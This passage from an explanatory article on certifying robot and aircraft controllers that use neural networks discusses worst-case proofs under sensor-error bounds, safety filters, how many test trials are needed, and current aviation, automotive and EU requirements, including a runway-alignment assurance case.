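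With u = −y, a disturbance of at most 0.02 m and a sensor error of at most e, the positioning robot ends each move within 0.02 + e of zero. A goal of radius 0.10 m therefore requires

0.02 + e ≤ 0.10,

so the tolerated error is 0.08 m. Over a long task no other controller can tolerate more.

Suppose the certifier requires a tolerated error of at least 1.5 times the largest measured error. Some invented sensors would fare as follows:

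| Sensor and test | Largest measured error | Tolerated error divided by measured error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser range finder | 0.02 m | 4 | Pass |
| Ultrasonic sensor | 0.05 m | 1.6 | Pass |
| Worn ultrasonic sensor | 0.06 m | 1.3 | Fail |
| Camera and network, tested at midday | 0.03 m | 2.7 | Pass |
| The same camera and network, tested at midday and in low sun | 0.50 m | 0.16 | Fail |

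The worn sensor fails although the proof covers an error of 0.06 m. The margin is there because the measured error may be too low. It works well for a sensor whose error grows gradually with age or temperature, since the guarantee still holds if the error grows by 20% or even 40%. But the camera's error jumps from 0.03 m to 0.50 m when the light changes. No ordinary margin would cover that jump, and a test at midday would not reveal it.

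The largest measured error also tends to increase with the number of readings, so a developer who takes 100 readings will usually get a better ratio than one who takes 10,000. The certifier can prevent this by prescribing the number and conditions of the readings. A conformal bound also helps, because it becomes infinite when there are too few calibration cases for the chosen coverage.

The tolerated sensor error also depends on the other assumptions. If the floor gets wet and the disturbance rises to 0.05 m, the tolerated error falls to 0.05 m, and the ultrasonic sensor has no margin left. A certificate should therefore state either that the limits on sensor error and disturbance must add up to at most 0.10 m, or the disturbance for which the sensor error limit of 0.08 m holds.

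A certificate must also specify whether its figure is for success or safety, because the tolerable sensor error can differ between them. With walls one metre either side of zero, the same robot tolerates an error of almost a metre before it can touch a wall.

### A proof for safety and a test for success

Under a fourth criterion, the developer proves that a filter keeps the robot safe and measures how often the robot completes its task.

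Suppose a large network chooses the positioning robot's commands from camera images, and the filter checks them using a separate laser range finder with an error of at most 0.02 m. If the laser gives the position y and the network proposes a command u, the next position differs from y + u by at most 0.04 m, of which 0.02 m is sensor error and 0.02 m is disturbance. The filter therefore passes the command only if y + u is less than 0.96 m from zero, and otherwise commands a move towards zero. This keeps the robot from ever touching a wall, whatever the camera's output. The developer tests success by counting how often the robot stops within 0.10 m of zero.

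A robot that never moves is safe here, but it can't exploit this criterion because it fails every trial that starts outside the goal. The developer has to run the trials with the filter on, since a filter can block commands needed to finish the task. The filter's proof still depends on a sensor bound, but that bound applies to a simple sensor that the developer can choose for this purpose.

This criterion suits learned controllers best of the four because it requires a proof only for a small component. It replaces the worst-case guarantee of success with a success rate under the tested conditions.

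### How much testing can show

If a robot fails each independent trial with probability p, it completes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/1,000 and n = 2,995, this is just under 5%. After 2,995 trials without a failure, a certifier can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4,740 trials in all to reach the same conclusion.

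Good robots can fail such a test. A robot that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995. To be likely to pass, a robot needs a failure rate considerably below the required one.

The number of trials grows in proportion as the required rate falls:

| Required failure rate | Trials without a failure | Time at two minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
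| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 11 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion | 11,400 years |

For failures that could destroy a large aircraft, the usual target is fewer than one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take a thousand aircraft flying nonstop for about 340 years, and a change to the software could require the testing to start again.

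Ten thousand copies of a simulator running at normal speed would finish three billion two-minute trials in just over a year. However, these trials would establish the failure rate only in the simulator. If the simulator never includes the evening sun, the trials can't reveal failures caused by the sun.

The trials also have to be independent and be run under the conditions of use. Suppose the developer runs 100 trials a day for 30 days, and the robot fails only in a certain kind of weather. The 3,000 successes amount to 30 observations of the weather. Even if the days are independent, the certifier can conclude only that this weather occurs on fewer than about 9.5% of days.

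### Why an unverified bound doesn't fill the gap

A worst-case proof covers rare combinations of errors without three billion trials. But if the bound comes from data, the developer still has to show how often errors exceed it. As long as the other assumptions hold,

chance that the robot fails ≤ chance that some error in the run exceeds the bound.

To use this inequality for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer needs 2,995 recorded runs in which no sensor error exceeds the bound. A direct test of the task requires the same number, so the proof lets the developer test the sensor instead of the task but does not reduce the amount of testing. A failure rate of 1 in a billion requires three billion runs.

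The sensor test can be harder to pass than a direct test of task success, because a robot often succeeds even when an error exceeds the limit. But one set of sensor recordings can be used for several controllers, if changing the controller doesn't change the errors. The recordings also show how close each run came to the limit. If the largest error in 3,000 runs was 0.03 m and the robot tolerates 0.08 m, that is more reassuring than 3,000 successes alone. Using this margin to claim a much lower failure rate requires an assumption about how quickly larger errors become rarer, and that assumption can be false if a cause of large errors was absent from all 3,000 runs.

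A proof fills the gap when the bound on sensor error has a physical basis. With a rotary encoder, for example, the developer has to test only for faults such as a slipping coupling, and can often add a second sensor to detect them.

### What aviation regulators accept

Aviation regulators have long considered formal proof as evidence about ordinary software. *Formal methods and digital systems validation for airborne systems*, a report accompanying a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook, already suggested what to consider when a developer offers formal methods in support of certification. Since 2011, a supplement called DO-333 has explained how developers can use formal analysis under DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software. A proof can replace some reviews and tests if the method is sound and the developer justifies its assumptions, but it does not replace all testing,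 according to slides from the aerospace manufacturer Collins Aerospace (2019).

A proof of a worst-case guarantee shows that software meets its written requirements. If a requirement contains an error bound for a camera, the proof gives no evidence that the bound is true.

For learned components, the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, expects evidence that a system "performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". The evidence includes robustness tests, performance monitoring and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment. The wording comes close to requiring task success as well as safety, because a system that only avoids harm doesn't perform its function. But "reliably" doesn't mean in every case, so a developer can meet the requirement without a worst-case proof.

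EASA accepts formal proof in principle. EASA and Collins Aerospace investigated formal methods as part of "learning assurance", EASA's term for evidence that a developer has trained and checked a model properly. EASA later said the project had identified formal methods as "efficient means to meet certification objectives". According to Collins Aerospace (2023), formal methods are an "anticipated" means of compliance for several key objectives. The project's example was a network that estimates how much longer a component will last, which is a much simpler problem than proving that a robot will reach a goal. In a further two-year project, EASA had Airbus Protect and two partners look for concrete ways to show compliance.

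The European rules are unfinished. As of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to comments on its first AI proposal, and a second proposal was to follow (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). An earlier EASA concept paper covered only the agency's two lower levels of automation. A new version in June 2026 added the highest level and reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error.

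The US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* states that AI must be shown to be safe before anyone uses it in aviation. The agency's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning adds that assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The FAA distinguishes between a learned system, which stays fixed after training, and a learning system, which keeps adapting. It warns that adaptation may weaken a system's original safety, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. A worst-case proof covers one set of weights, so it no longer applies once a learning system's weights change.

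The FAA has not yet made this a standard procedure. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report from its research programme, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts.

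Both regulators are waiting for a common industry standard that SAE International is writing as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. By autumn 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft and had moved the target to 31 December. A separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. Many robot controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, so even the finished standard may leave open questions about them.

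### Cars, robots and European law

Outside aviation, formal proof is optional too:

| Standard or law | What it covers | Formal proof | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles that arise without a fault, such as a camera's failure to detect a pedestrian | Optional | Only where failure causes a hazard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | Optional | Only where failure causes a hazard |
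| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Optional | Not as a separate requirement |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Safety of industrial robots and their installations | Optional | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Health and safety requirements for machinery | Optional | No |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Optional | Accuracy and robustness, but not success in every case |

ISO 21448 comes closest to addressing learned perception, because it treats the limitations of a working sensor as a source of danger. It requires the developer to look for known and unknown hazardous situations and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600 requires a complete safety argument but sets no numerical pass mark. Showing that a controller tolerates a given sensor error, with a measured margin, could therefore serve as evidence under either standard, but would not be enough by itself.

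Two requirements in the European Union's Machinery Regulation read like worst-case guarantees. Errors in the control logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations", and a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space. A verified filter that confines a robot arm to a marked area would be direct evidence for the second requirement. Neither requires the arm to complete its task. The regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* page.

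*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also took machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly. The European Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery rules have their own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

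The same regulation distinguishes safety from task success. A component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system intended only for automation, convenience or better performance has no such function. The definition therefore covers a warehouse robot's collision filter but not a system that only helps it deliver boxes on time. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. If a robot holds up a patient, failing at the task is dangerous, so the safety rules also cover task success.

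The European Union requires rule-makers to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules. One aim of EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* task is to meet this obligation.

### An assurance case for a network that steers on the runway

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system with the evidence for it. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) develop one for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. They assume the system has the highest level of criticality, at which a failure can be catastrophic. The engineers, most of them at GE Aerospace, wrote the report for the FAA, but it is not FAA policy.

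The task is almost the same as TaxiNet's. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, each feed a separate network that estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A filter in front of each network rejects images unlike the training data. A flight management system combines the networks' estimates and instructs the autopilot.

Here, the controller must succeed at its task to be safe. In the hazard assessment, a loss of steering is as catastrophic as wrong steering, because an aircraft at landing speed must still be steered. If the input filters reject the images from all three cameras, they prevent wrong estimates but cause a loss of steering.

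The argument consists of three claims:

- Intent: the written requirements capture what the users of the system need.
- Correctness: the component meets those requirements in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: nothing in the component beyond the requirements has an unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the difficult property to establish for a neural network, because engineers cannot trace each weight to a requirement and remove what is left over, as they can with the parts of an ordinary program. Paul and colleagues therefore require the developer to identify every way the component could contribute to a hazard, and to counter each with a requirement on the component or on the system that uses its output.

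One such requirement is that the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If each camera system failed independently in one landing in 1,000, all three would fail together in one landing in a billion, and a few thousand landings could test each system's failure rate. But darkness affects all three cameras. If it misled them together in one landing in 10,000, the combined failure rate would be 100,000 times higher. Two networks that make the same mistake would also agree, so the system would not announce a failure.

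Paul and colleagues use a public network trained on 179,327 simulated images and tested on 26,396. Its average squared error, combined over the two outputs, was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud. At night it was 15.7, even though the training set contained more than 45,000 night images. These averages do not bound the error on any single image.

The requirements have no such limit either. The network "shall compute the angle" between the aircraft and the runway centreline, but the requirement doesn't state how accurately. A worst-case analysis could supply the limit. An engineer would calculate the largest heading and position errors at which the aircraft still stays on the runway, much as Lin and colleagues did for TaxiNet, and write them into the requirement as limits. Test data could then refute the claim, which is impossible without a limit.

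The case is a plan for an argument, and the developer of a real system would have to support every premise behind each claim with evidence. Paul and colleagues leave the choice of method open, so developers can use formal proof but don't have to. They keep the data for the final check separate from the development data, which makes it harder for a developer to tune a network to the test. They also acknowledge that the foreseeable conditions are practically unbounded. The network may always meet an ordinary image that it wasn't trained on and give a wrong answer, and it is hard to prove that the list of possible failures is complete.

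### Arguments for and against a worst-case criterion

One argument for requiring worst-case guarantees is that they cover failures too rare for testing to find. Failures often need several conditions at once. If a failure requires five independent conditions, each present in one run in 100, it occurs once in ten billion runs. A failure that rare hardly matters, but the conditions may not be independent. Fog can bring several of them together, and an attacker can arrange them deliberately. A proof is valuable in these cases, as long as the resulting errors stay within the bound it assumes.

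A proof also helps investigators after an accident. If a robot with a valid proof fails, at least one of the proof's listed assumptions was false, or the robot was running a different program from the one in the proof. Investigators can check these possibilities one by one, whereas a record of 2,995 successes gives them no list of possible causes. They can do this only if the robot stored enough data to reconstruct its true position, so the certifier would have to require robots to store it.

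Critics can object that the criterion treats very different robots alike, because the guarantee fails whether a sensor exceeds the tolerated error once in ten years or every morning. The certifier can answer this by also limiting how often errors may exceed 0.08 m. The robot is then guaranteed to succeed with probability at least 1 − d, and the amount of testing needed depends on d.

A strict criterion may also keep useful robots out of service. Many tasks have no strategy that guarantees success, and people may keep doing a dangerous job because no robot could be certified for it. For such jobs, a certifier can compare the robot's failure rate with the rate at which people now fail or get hurt. A worst-case proof contributes little to that comparison because it doesn't estimate how often anything happens.

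Some tasks, such as "tidy the kitchen", are hard to state as a precise set of goal states, unlike "stop within 0.10 m of zero". A developer can replace the instruction with conditions that a sensor can check, such as every cup standing upright on a certain shelf. The proof then covers only those conditions, so the certifier has to judge whether meeting them amounts to a tidy kitchen.

The size of modern controllers is a further obstacle, since tools can prove success only for small networks and small sets of starting states. A verified filter avoids this problem for safety by stopping bad commands, but it can't guarantee success because it can't complete the task. A developer could add a small verified controller that takes over and completes the task, but if it can do so in every case, the large controller is needed only for speed or convenience.

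The objection about the error bound is harder to answer because, for learned perception, the bound comes from data, and the data can't support the very low failure rates for which a proof would be most useful. A certifier can accept worst-case claims only where the bound has a physical basis, and treat every claim that depends on a camera and a neural network as statistical. Under that rule, a robot that needs its camera to find the goal could get a worst-case certificate for safety but not for success.
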